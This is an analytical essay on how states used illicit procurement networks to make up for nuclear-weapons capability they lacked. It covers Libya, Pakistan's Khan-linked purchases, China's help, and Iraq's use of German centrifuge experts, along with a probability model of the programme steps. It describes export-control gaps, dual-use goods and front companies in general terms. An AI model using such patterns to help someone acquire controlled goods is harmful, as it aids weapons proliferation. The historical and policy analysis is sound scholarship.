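# Illicit procurement networks as substitutes for weapons capability a buyer cannot develop

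## What can be bought and what must be learned

An illicit procurement network consists of buyers, middlemen, makers and shippers who obtain controlled or sensitive goods while hiding the goods' purpose or destination. States that could not build a nuclear weapon unaided have used such networks to get what they could not make. Libya's case shows that even a large purchase can achieve little. In the early 2000s, Libya ordered 10,000 gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. Components arrived in bulk, but the rotating parts never came, and Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 without having enriched any uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) documents the case.

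Fourteen states operated enrichment plants in 2016, and three of them (Iran, Pakistan and North Korea) used centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016). Such buyers have reason to hide their purchases, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to forgo them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. Suppliers' governments also restrict what can be exported, which affects states outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, as well.

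### The stages of a programme

A programme starts with uranium. Mills turn the ore into a concentrate, which is fairly easy to obtain; Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of it from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In the second stage, conversion, a chemical plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges can process as a gas.

Enrichment comes next, because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form most useful for a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge spins the gas at high speed to partly separate the two forms. One machine changes the mixture very little, so engineers link many in a cascade, where each stage further enriches the richer gas from the stage before. Power reactors typically run on uranium with up to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%.

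Those percentages are a poor measure of the work involved. The early stages take the most work because there is so much uranium-238 to remove, as the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explained in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). A buyer that obtains uranium already enriched to 5% has therefore skipped far more of the work than the figure suggests.

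Plutonium is a different route to the same point. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel.

Once it has either material, the programme must design and manufacture a weapon, which means turning the material into metal components and building a device to set off the chain reaction. The last step is delivery, usually by missile or aircraft, which limits the weapon's size and weight. In RUSI's *Trump said he 'obliterated' Iran's nuclear program* (2026), Darya Dolzikova, a researcher at a London think tank, described highly enriched uranium as one step in a "complex chain".

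The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually producing the nuclear material. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called this the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries because of the cost, the resources required and the risk of discovery. The office estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret programme would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance that it would work or stay hidden. It saw little value in restricting exports of high-performance computers because a first weapon did not require them.

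Acton's later figures support the same conclusion. About 110 states could make at least some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use, but only fifteen operated an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Part of that gap exists because many states want neither. Still, Acton estimated that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state working from stolen information and components.

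The stages after enrichment are also hard. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), IAEA reports indicated that Iran had neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system. In 2022 a US official estimated that this remaining work would take Iran about a year. A state must complete all of this work, but it can do some of it while still enriching, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the stages.

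### What a buyer can acquire

The more processed a material is when bought, the more work it saves the buyer. Uranium concentrate leaves every later stage to the buyer. Uranium hexafluoride removes the immediate need for a conversion plant. Libya explored buying 20 tonnes of it and received about 2. Weapons-grade material would remove the hardest stage, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that buying it on the black market could cost many times less than producing it. As of 1993, however, the office had no reliable evidence that smugglers had taken militarily significant quantities out of the former Soviet Union.

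Buying components spares the buyer much of the precision manufacturing. The buyer must still assemble the machines, test them, connect them in a cascade and keep the cascade running, and a single missing part can make the rest useless. Many components are dual-use goods, with civilian as well as weapons uses, which makes them easier to obtain but not easier to use. Some pressure sensors, for example, do the same job in an enrichment plant as in other industries.

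A buyer of machine tools can make its own components, provided that it has machinists, suitable materials and accurate drawings. It can then replace what breaks and depends less on the next shipment. Libya acquired a precision workshop through the Khan network in late 2001, two years before it gave up its weapons programme. Equipment can also replace some of the skill a buyer would otherwise need. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into equipment that a laboratory can buy and train its staff to use. The skill a buyer needs can therefore fall as a technology matures, so a judgement about what buyers can manage may go out of date.

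Designs are the easiest thing to pass on, but they leave the buyer with the most to do, since everything in them still has to be made. Much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which the IAEA called a matter of serious concern. Libya received weapon design documents in late 2001 or early 2002, but the IAEA concluded that Libya could not manufacture the components.

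Hired people bring some of the missing skill with them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that individual specialists could speed up a programme considerably, mainly by steering it away from unworkable designs. Earlier, Berkeley's physicists had published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but according to Dennis, other laboratories often could not build one without a Berkeley student. A specialist also needs colleagues who can learn and an industry that can supply them. One foreign expert helped Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not produce a working centrifuge in that time.

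Finished systems require the least skill from the buyer at the start. Enrichment plants in the United States and France use centrifuges that Urenco supplied as a "black box", under terms that keep the operators from learning the classified details of the design. Running these plants does not give the operators the ability to build another. That may suit a lawful customer, who can still turn to the supplier when something goes wrong, but a smuggler's customer has no such assurance. In 1986 Libya bought a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, assembled part of it and never operated it. Dennis argues that even if Khan had delivered an entire weapons complex, Libya would have depended on him for the skills to assemble a weapon.

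### Skill that does not come with the goods

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of why instructions are not enough. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts with a cyclist who can ride without being able to explain how she keeps her balance, and who may even have a mistaken theory of it. Tacit knowledge is skill of this sort, which people learn by practice and which drawings and instructions do not convey. A teacher can help, but the pupil has to learn the last part by trying. Polanyi accepted that close study can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this may help in training, but he argued that a learner who masters the movements one by one still has to discover how to combine them.

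A weapons programme has many such gaps. A drawing specifies a part but may not explain why the designer chose a particular dimension, or which departures from the drawing are harmless. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), observes that technology usually spreads as devices and written instructions, without the tacit knowledge a new owner needs to understand or even run it. How much this has slowed real programmes is disputed. Dennis himself thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a determined state but does not stop it.

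Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, much as students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier. For a weapons programme, absorptive capacity means the trained people, industry and organisation it needs to use what it buys.

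Two parts of their argument carry over well from firms to states. First, organisations rely on "gatekeepers", the few employees who follow outside developments and translate them for everyone else. A gatekeeper's knowledge does not make the organisation capable, because colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. A state that hires one brilliant foreigner has the same difficulty. Second, learning builds on earlier learning, so an organisation that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later, however much it is willing to spend.

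A buyer must also be able to judge the value of what it is offered. When Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya, in 1984, a Libyan official turned it down because the scientific and industrial demands were beyond the country at the time. An organisation that understood the work less well might have bought at once. Montgomery observes more generally that states that seek outside help are often those least able to benefit from it.

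### The logic of substitution

Probability helps show when a purchase can replace a missing ability. A weapon programme is a conjunctive task, meaning that it succeeds only if every step succeeds. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons, whose lethality is roughly proportional to the amount of agent dispersed. A nuclear weapon produces no yield unless certain conditions are met together, so a state must overcome a series of obstacles before it has even one.

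Such a chain can never be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. This follows from the conjunction rule: the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned that intuitive judgements often break this rule. An observer who sees four impressive achievements and one gap may well overrate the whole programme.

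Each separate step, however, is disjunctive. A state can complete it in any one of several ways, and Acton lists trade, theft and development at home. Suppose that a state's own development of a step succeeds with probability *d*, and that a purchase succeeds with probability *b*. Success here means that the purchase gets the step done; a crate that arrives and stays shut does not count. If the two attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*), and so the step succeeds with probability

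1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*).

The programme's chance is the product of these figures over all its steps.

In an imaginary five-step programme, a strong buyer has *d* = 0.9 on four steps and 0.2 on the fifth. Without any purchase, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 13%. Finding a supplier with *b* = 0.7 for the weak step raises that step to 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76 and the programme's chance to 50%. The same effort spent on a strong step would have raised that step from 0.9 to 0.97 and the programme's chance from 13% to only 14%.

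A weak buyer has *d* = 0.2 on every step and can find suppliers for three of the five, again with *b* = 0.7. It makes three times as many purchases as the strong buyer, and each is just as good, but its chance of completing all five steps is only about 2%.

| Buyer | Chance at each of the five steps | Programme's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, no purchase | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 13% |
| Strong, one purchase | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.76 | 50% |
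| Weak, no purchase | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.03% |
| Weak, three purchases | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76, 0.2, 0.2 | 2% |

The two steps that the weak buyer cannot buy limit its chance of success. Even if its purchases for the other three were flawless, its chance would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If it could find suppliers for all five steps at *b* = 0.7, its chance would be 25%.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *d* or *b* for a real programme. The independence assumption is the most likely to fail, and it can fail in more than one place.

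Within a single step, *b* is likely to depend on *d*, because the engineers who might have developed a machine are the same people who would have to install a bought one. This is a form of absorptive capacity, and unless adjusted for it, the formula overstates the weak buyer's chance of success. If the weak buyer's deliveries arrive as reliably as before but it can make only half as many of them work, *b* falls to 0.35 and the programme's chance of success drops from about 2% to 0.4%.

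Purchases for different steps may also succeed or fail together. If one network supplies all three of the weak buyer's purchases and the authorities expose it, the chance of success at every step returns to 0.2 and the programme's chance drops to 0.03%. If the strong buyer lost its one supplier, its programme's chance would return to 13%, a serious setback, but most of the programme would remain intact.

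Sharing one supplier across all three purchases does not necessarily lower the weak buyer's chance of success, as judged before anyone knows whether the network will survive. If the network has a 70% chance of surviving, and the purchases all work when it survives and all fail when it doesn't, the overall chance is about 2.8%. This is slightly better than with three separate suppliers, because a task that needs every purchase to work is more likely to succeed when the purchases work or fail together. But it also means that an outside government can make all three fail by breaking up one organisation.

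Exposure can also damage the steps a buyer carries out itself. When investigators uncovered the Khan network, Montgomery notes, they learned about its customers' programmes, and knowledge of the equipment later helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant. In the model, *d* falls along with *b*.

The formula also leaves out time. It assumes one attempt at each step, whereas a real programme can fail, learn something and try again. Five independent attempts with a 0.2 chance each have a 0.67 chance of succeeding at least once, nearly as good as a single purchase with a 0.7 chance. A state with years to spare and no interruptions may therefore complete a step that it could neither buy nor master on the first try.

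## Pakistan buys an enrichment plant in parts, 1974–1987

Pakistan tried to buy the means to obtain both plutonium and enriched uranium for a bomb. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French firm for a plutonium reprocessing plant. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Pakistan also pursued uranium enrichment, secretly buying the parts for a plant piece by piece.

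Pakistan was buying the French plant under a single, publicly known contract, for equipment that supplier governments already controlled. France cancelled the contract in 1978, partly because the United States urged it to, leaving the site unfinished. The enrichment plant had no single contract that a government could cancel. American analysts also expected Pakistan to use plutonium and did not examine what a poor country could do by buying dual-use goods, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. On 26 April 1978 the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. Pakistani engineers had enriched uranium for the first time three weeks earlier, according to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

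### Drawings and a list of suppliers

A.Q. Khan had trained as a metallurgist in the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he visited the partner's enrichment plant at Almelo, with his employers' consent but without the clearance he needed. He wrote to Bhutto in September 1974 to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and for 16 days he had unsupervised access to them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied drawings and, by Laufer's count, contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

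How much Khan took is still uncertain. Dutch officials concluded in a secret 1979 report that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reported that the government kept this from parliament for some 25 years. Laufer traces the P-1, the first centrifuge Khan's team built, to a German design. Experts cited by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, saw features of a later Dutch model in the P-1.

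The list of companies may have been as useful to Pakistan as the drawings. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued this in a Commons debate in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). He said that the physics of a nuclear explosion was widely understood, and that Khan offered engineering detail and knowledge of where a country with a tiny industrial base could get parts it could not conceivably make. Many of the firms Pakistan approached were Urenco suppliers that had already learned to work to the standard a centrifuge requires. Pakistan could therefore buy the results of their tacit knowledge without acquiring the knowledge itself.

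Pakistan started buying parts before Khan went home. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about inverters, the electrical units that drive centrifuge motors.

### Why the parts passed

The main exporting governments had recently formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. The list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use but not dual-use goods, which a centrifuge plant contains in large numbers. A firm that needed its government's permission to sell a centrifuge could often sell the materials and electrical equipment for one without permission.

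In 1976 Van Doorne Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, the Netherlands, supplied Pakistan with about 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. It had no export licence. The Dutch economics ministry said it had warned the firm, orally and in writing, to stop. The firm's manager replied that the tubes were very common and could be ordered anywhere. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, reports that a ministry official conceded that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, but expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one. Traders therefore had to decide for themselves whether to apply, though applying could lose them the order. The official also expected that it would be hard to prove the firm had known what the tubes were for.

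### The British inverters

Inverters were harder to control because they had many ordinary industrial uses and several countries made them. Team, a German company, had bought some for Pakistan from the Swindon factory of Emerson, an American firm. When Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, asked ministers about the sale in July 1978, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that even equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not been under British export control at the time (Hansard, 1978). Britain had since begun to control such equipment, but the new rule did not cover general-purpose inverters.

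Emerson meanwhile had a further contract. A press report summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) put it at £1.25 million for 12 large inverters. The British intermediary was Weargate, a small company that Dalyell later described as an alleged dummy. The government now had to decide whether to put inverters on its control list, and the Foreign Office's file for 1978 records both sides of the argument.

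Opponents of a ban doubted that it would work. One letter, summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), warned that officials would have to judge the end use of a great many harmless orders, and that suppliers' refusal to sell to Pakistan might only delay it. A paper summarised in *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) argued that if the order were cancelled, Emerson would lose jobs and profits, possibly for nothing. According to the paper, the customer already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, full information on their design, and engineers trained to maintain and repair them, so it could probably have an ordinary electronics manufacturer make copies.

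In the note summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113*, officials who favoured a ban reasoned that Pakistan would need much longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them. They accepted that if another country filled the order, refusing it would only hurt the British manufacturer. The Department of Industry therefore listed alternative suppliers in order of their ability to make the equipment, so that diplomats could approach the most capable first.

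Ministers chose to control inverter exports and refuse the licence. The control took effect on 9 November 1978, but some of the goods had already been shipped. Allaun told the Commons in July 1979 that a third of the order had reached Pakistan before the government stopped it, and that the rest was finished and still in the factory (Hansard, 1979). Officials had described a shipment in August 1978 as an ordinary power supply unrelated to the contract. When Allaun said that it had turned out to be relevant to the weapons programme, the minister in the new Conservative government said he could not account for his predecessor's decision, and he did not defend the officials' description.

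Dalyell thought the Dutch shared the blame. They had suspected Khan for years without telling their British and German partners, and he argued that British officials might have understood the inverter order sooner if they had been told.

Opponents of the ban were right that Pakistan could copy the equipment. According to the National Security Archive, it soon learned to manufacture its own inverters. But it had British examples to work from, so we can infer little about how long it would have taken without them. Copying also did not immediately end the demand for imports. According to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023), Emerson told the Department of Energy in 1980 about a possible new Pakistani order. Documents in Burr's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015) show that American officials were still pressing Turkey to control its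 inverter exports in 1984.

An early purchase that came with training and documentation improved Pakistan's chance of making the next batch itself, so a ban imposed after the first delivery was much less effective than the same ban would have been a year or two earlier.

### The campaign to close off suppliers

At the start of November 1978, Britain began asking other governments to control exports of inverters. Within days the United States followed with a demarche, a formal diplomatic request, to 12 governments. The United States also asked them to watch for Pakistani attempts to buy reprocessing equipment, and told them that Pakistan was already working on a weapon design. By August 1981 American diplomats had sent about 300 such requests, according to an official report from that month. The National Security Archive (2011) published the report with telegrams from the start of the campaign.

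Most governments agreed that there was a problem, but fewer were eager to change their rules. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. Swedish officials worried about how to restrict goods that were not on the trigger list. The United States and Britain did not approach every possible supplier. Washington held back from contacting Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, partly because one of them might warn Pakistan, and Britain decided against contacting the Soviet Union. The State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan get a bomb.

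The campaign's stated aim was to delay Pakistan. In the 1981 report, Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that Pakistan was short of scientists, managers and especially engineers, and that the requests were meant to keep it from making up the shortage with other countries' industry. Pakistan would lose time if it had to make a part at home, even if it succeeded. Williamson judged the effort relatively successful against enrichment, and less so against reprocessing. It had stopped the supply of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and of another precision part from France, although 1,000 of the French parts got through. West Germany halted exports of inverters and some other items only after several rounds of pressure.

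His agency claimed to have delayed enrichment by two years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. The agency was judging its own work, and nobody can observe how fast the programme would have gone without the campaign, but comparing the outcome with a forecast from the time gives a rough check. In January 1979 US intelligence expected Pakistan to be able to test a weapon using highly enriched uranium by 1983, with 1984 more likely. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), citing the nuclear analyst David Albright, says that Pakistan had enough of the material for a weapon by 1983, which would mean no delay against the forecast. But in August 1984 American intelligence officials still thought that a militarily significant quantity was at least two years away,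 which would put the programme about two years behind. The evidence is consistent with anything from no delay to roughly the two years that the agency claimed.

The campaign started late. In December 1978 the CIA reported that Pakistan's purchasing network was larger and more sophisticated than it had realised. A month later it concluded that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical designs, plans and expertise, and that export controls could now only "marginally complicate" the programme.

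Washington also wanted other things from Pakistan. It cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In November the American envoy Gerard Smith toured western Europe and found little enthusiasm for a tougher line. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the next month, and Pakistan became the main channel for American support to the Afghan resistance. The requests to suppliers continued, but direct pressure on Pakistan eased. Hibbs (2008), in *Pakistan's Bomb*, doubted that firmer action would have ended the programme. He noted that the United States had shut down weapons work in Taiwan and South Korea, but that both, unlike Pakistan, depended on it entirely for their security.

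### What Pakistani engineers had to work out

The CIA concluded in January 1979 that Pakistan had all the critical technology, but this was slightly wrong. Khan's drawings were incomplete, and he had not brought with him the methods Dutch engineers had found to keep their centrifuges from vibrating so badly that they crashed. His team had to solve that problem itself.

The dates suggest that scaling up to a full plant was harder for Pakistan than building the first centrifuges. Khan came home in December 1975, and by April 1978 his laboratory had working prototypes and a first trace of enriched uranium. That was quick for a country whose technical skills the CIA called rudimentary in the same month. Going from a few working machines to a plant that could supply a weapon took at least five more years. The physicist R. Scott Kemp has since argued that the European design was so demanding that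 choosing it delayed Pakistan by years. By 1987 Khan's laboratory was publishing technical papers on its centrifuges, which Laufer takes as evidence that it had become competent in many aspects of their design and operation.

In *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), Mansoor Ahmed gives much more weight to domestic work and much less to A.Q. Khan. His history draws on the papers of Munir Ahmad Khan, who chaired the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from 1972 to 1991 and was A.Q. Khan's chief rival. By Ahmed's account, the commission had already identified centrifuges as the most promising method when A.Q. Khan offered to help. Bhutto approved a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, ten months before A.Q. Khan returned. Butt organised the foreign purchasing under Munir Khan's supervision. The commission's engineers improvised and aimed to make as much as they could in Pakistan, an ambition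 A.Q. Khan looked down on. Ahmed does accept that the stolen information gave the engineers confidence and helped them list what they needed.

Ahmed's sources favor Munir Khan. Fair (2023), reviewing the book, pointed out that Munir Khan was Ahmed's uncle, as Ahmed himself discloses, and that the people he interviewed may have expected him to take the family's side. Other evidence supports one part of his account: Butt was already shopping for parts in August 1975, when A.Q. Khan still worked in the Netherlands. This is not decisive, because A.Q. Khan had written to Bhutto almost a year earlier and many of the orders went to companies he knew.

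Purchasing remains central in Ahmed's version, though under a different manager. He has since objected to the phrase "illicit procurement" as a misreading of Pakistan's nuclear history, according to Quwa's *Pulse Check Season 1, Episode 7*. He has a point about the early years, because Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and many of the sales broke no law in the seller's country. His account also better explains why the purchases worked. If he is right, Pakistan had a laboratory and a staff in place before the drawings arrived, which gave it the absorptive capacity that Libya lacked.

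An order Munir Khan gave in 1975 also helps to explain why the controls came too late. He saw suppliers tightening their rules after India's nuclear test, so he told his staff to stockpile all the materials and equipment for the project within two years. If they met his deadline, they finished about a year before Britain put inverters on its export control list.

### Help from China

China provided things that no middleman offered. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* summarises 2009 reporting on the exchange by R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick of the *Washington Post*, who relied partly on A.Q. Khan's own account. Mao Zedong and Bhutto set the terms in 1976. China eventually supplied a weapon design, uranium hexafluoride and 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In return, Pakistan shared the centrifuge technology that Khan had stolen and helped China build an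 enrichment plant.

Pakistan's government later blamed Khan alone for selling nuclear technology abroad, so he had a reason to show that governments had traded in it too. But other evidence supports at least part of his story. The State Department concluded in a 1983 report that China had cooperated with Pakistan on producing weapons material and possibly also on weapon design. The weapon drawings that Libya later received from Khan's network reportedly came from China and had notes in Chinese in the margins. The claim about the 50 kilograms of uranium has the weakest support, since it depends most heavily on Khan.

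If Khan was telling the truth about the uranium, Pakistan could have built a first weapon without waiting for its own plant. The gift would have covered the hardest stage of the programme, but only once. Pakistan's purchases in Europe had mostly served enrichment and reprocessing rather than weapon design, and a design that China had already tested would have saved Pakistan's physicists from pursuing ideas that did not work.

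### What Pakistan was still trying to buy

Two American prosecutions offer some evidence of what Pakistan lacked in the 1980s. In July 1984 customs agents at Houston airport arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out 50 krytrons, fast electronic switches that can help to trigger a nuclear weapon. Documents linked him to Butt, but according to the journalist Seymour Hersh, the government's lawyers in Houston did not understand their significance. Vaid pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in a plea bargain, and the United States deported him. Burr shows that an official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote afterwards that the State Department might have held back for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. The order suggests that Pakistan was by then working on the weapon as well as its fuel, and that it had no adequate source of krytrons at home.

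US federal agents arrested Arshad Pervez in July 1987 after he tried to bribe a customs official for an export licence. He was seeking beryllium, a metal with uses in nuclear weapons, and a high-strength steel suited to centrifuges. A licence application listed among the trial exhibits, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, covers about 25 tonnes of the steel, costing some $260,000. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, denied that Pervez had any connection with his government and said the steel had 20 or more uses. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that the only apparent use for that grade was in centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive (2013). A court convicted Pervez, but President Reagan continued aid to Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan.

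In 1976 Pakistan had bought thousands of finished steel tubes. Now its agents wanted raw steel, which suggests that Pakistani workshops could shape the parts but no Pakistani mill could produce the metal. The change was not complete, because in 1985 a Pakistani company had also tried and failed to buy finished tubes in West Germany.

Orders like these are imperfect evidence of need. The known orders are only those that the authorities caught, and a state may import what it could make because the foreign product is better or cheaper. Laufer also reports that by the mid-1980s Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan required, the beginning of the export business that later supplied Iran and Libya. Some orders that seem to show a shortage in Pakistan may therefore have been for other customers.

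Pakistan had meanwhile enriched uranium to weapons grade. Zia had accepted a 5% limit on enrichment in his dealings with Reagan. In August 1987, less than a month after the Pervez arrest, Armacost told Zia that, according to American information, the Kahuta plant had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed off the charge and said Washington would have to take his word.

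## Iraq's imported machines and foreign specialists, 1980–1991

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France and was about to start up. Israel was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq soon found that it could not buy a replacement, and by the end of the year its leaders had approved a secret programme to enrich uranium. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, though it also pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route.

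### Machines Iraq could build itself

Iraqi scientists compared enrichment methods that year and judged the gas centrifuge too difficult. They chose electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter ones curve slightly more sharply. The United States had used the method to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had later declassified much of it. Albright (1997) explains the choice in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, drawing on his part in the later inspections. The science was in the open literature, export control lists did not cover the main equipment, and large static machines suited engineers with little experience. Each machine also worked independently, so a breakdown in one would not stop the others. The Iraqis accepted that the method would take years to develop and require a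 lot of money, labour and uranium.

Iraq separated its first uranium in January 1986. In April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav company to put up the buildings for a full plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for about $110 million. Iraq learned enough from this purchase to put up the next set of buildings itself. An Iraqi contractor reused the plans, with small changes, for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, where no foreigners worked. Construction there was 80 to 90% complete when coalition aircraft bombed the site in 1991.

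Tarmiya was meant to hold 90 separators, but engineers had installed only eight by January 1991. These broke down repeatedly, and in November 1990, their best month, they produced at about 5% of the planned rate. Some components were badly made, and Iraq did not have enough trained staff for even one plant. In all, the programme produced about 1,300 grams of enriched uranium. Almost none of it was highly enriched, though a few grams made in 1989 were enriched above 20%. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official, said the scientists had made those few grams to quiet critics of the delays.

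Iraq also tried to save time by buying slightly enriched uranium abroad, outside IAEA inspection. An Iraqi study of September 1987 estimated that Tarmiya could produce its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about 24 months with this material, instead of about 40 months with natural uranium. Iraq later said that it had failed to buy any, and inspectors found no evidence to the contrary.

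### What the German specialists added

In 1985, Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990. Within two years they knew they would miss the deadline. An extract from Braut-Hegghammer's book, posted on the blog The Page 99 Test (2016), describes how they met, discussed this for hours and decided not to tell him. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) recounts that when they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency. Saddam put that agency's head, his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, in charge of the whole weapons programme. Kamel then ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad.

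Another group of scientists, under Mahdi Ubeidy, had been working with little success on gaseous diffusion, a different method of enrichment. In August 1987 they split from the rest of the programme and began work on centrifuges at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. They started with an old, unclassified American design. Their centrifuge would not reach its intended speed, and they did not understand why until they imported a German balancing machine and found that the rotating parts were badly made. They never enriched uranium with this design, but one of the Iraqis said later that without the experience the team might not have understood the German drawings that followed. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea that learning builds on earlier learning.

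Iraq obtained the centrifuge drawings through H+H Metalform, a German company that also supplied its missile programme. Iraq had secretly bought half of the company in 1987, according to *H+H Metalform*, an online history from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. In August 1988 Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert at the German firm MAN, travelled to Baghdad with a retired colleague, Walter Busse, and handed over two secret assembly drawings. Drawings of individual components and about 70 classified reports followed. Karl Heinz Schaab, a former MAN technician who now ran a small workshop, began helping in the spring of 1989 and supplied about 90 more secret reports. Later that year some 20 Iraqis took courses at Interatom, a company that built cascades for Urenco. Interatom did not know why the Iraqis had come.

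Albright calls the designs "critical, but not sufficient" in his report, which Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks reproduces in full. The designs did not specify every part, and the Iraqis still had to set up their own testing and small-scale manufacturing.

Iraq was also paying for expertise, as Schaab's work shows. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, draws on his statement to a German court to describe a meeting in Baghdad in June 1989. The Iraqis showed him an assembly drawing and asked whether the machine was old or new. He told them that Germany still used it, as far as he knew, but that a different type was the future. They could not have learned this from the drawing, and it bore directly on where they should put their effort. They also kept asking how to balance the rotors, and he could explain a procedure,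 answer questions about it and sketch what he meant.

Schaab supplied about 40 finished rotors, built test equipment, agreed to be in Baghdad for about a week when one piece arrived, and helped assemble Iraq's first working prototype in 1990. Ubeidy valued him because he was "very good with his hands", while Stemmler was stronger on theory. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, Schaab recalls drawing by hand so that the Iraqis could follow what Stemmler was telling them.

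This sort of skill is narrow, however, so hiring a centrifuge expert was not enough unless he had done the particular job. Schaab knew how to make carbon-fibre rotors but could tell the Iraqis little when they asked about a step in making steel ones. H+H had agreed to supply about 50 steel rotors but could not make them to the required standard, which held up the whole project.

A German court later tried Schaab for treason. In June 1999 it limited the case to the classified documents he had supplied for an advanced centrifuge, leaving out the practical help that the Iraqis had prized.

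### When the supplies stopped

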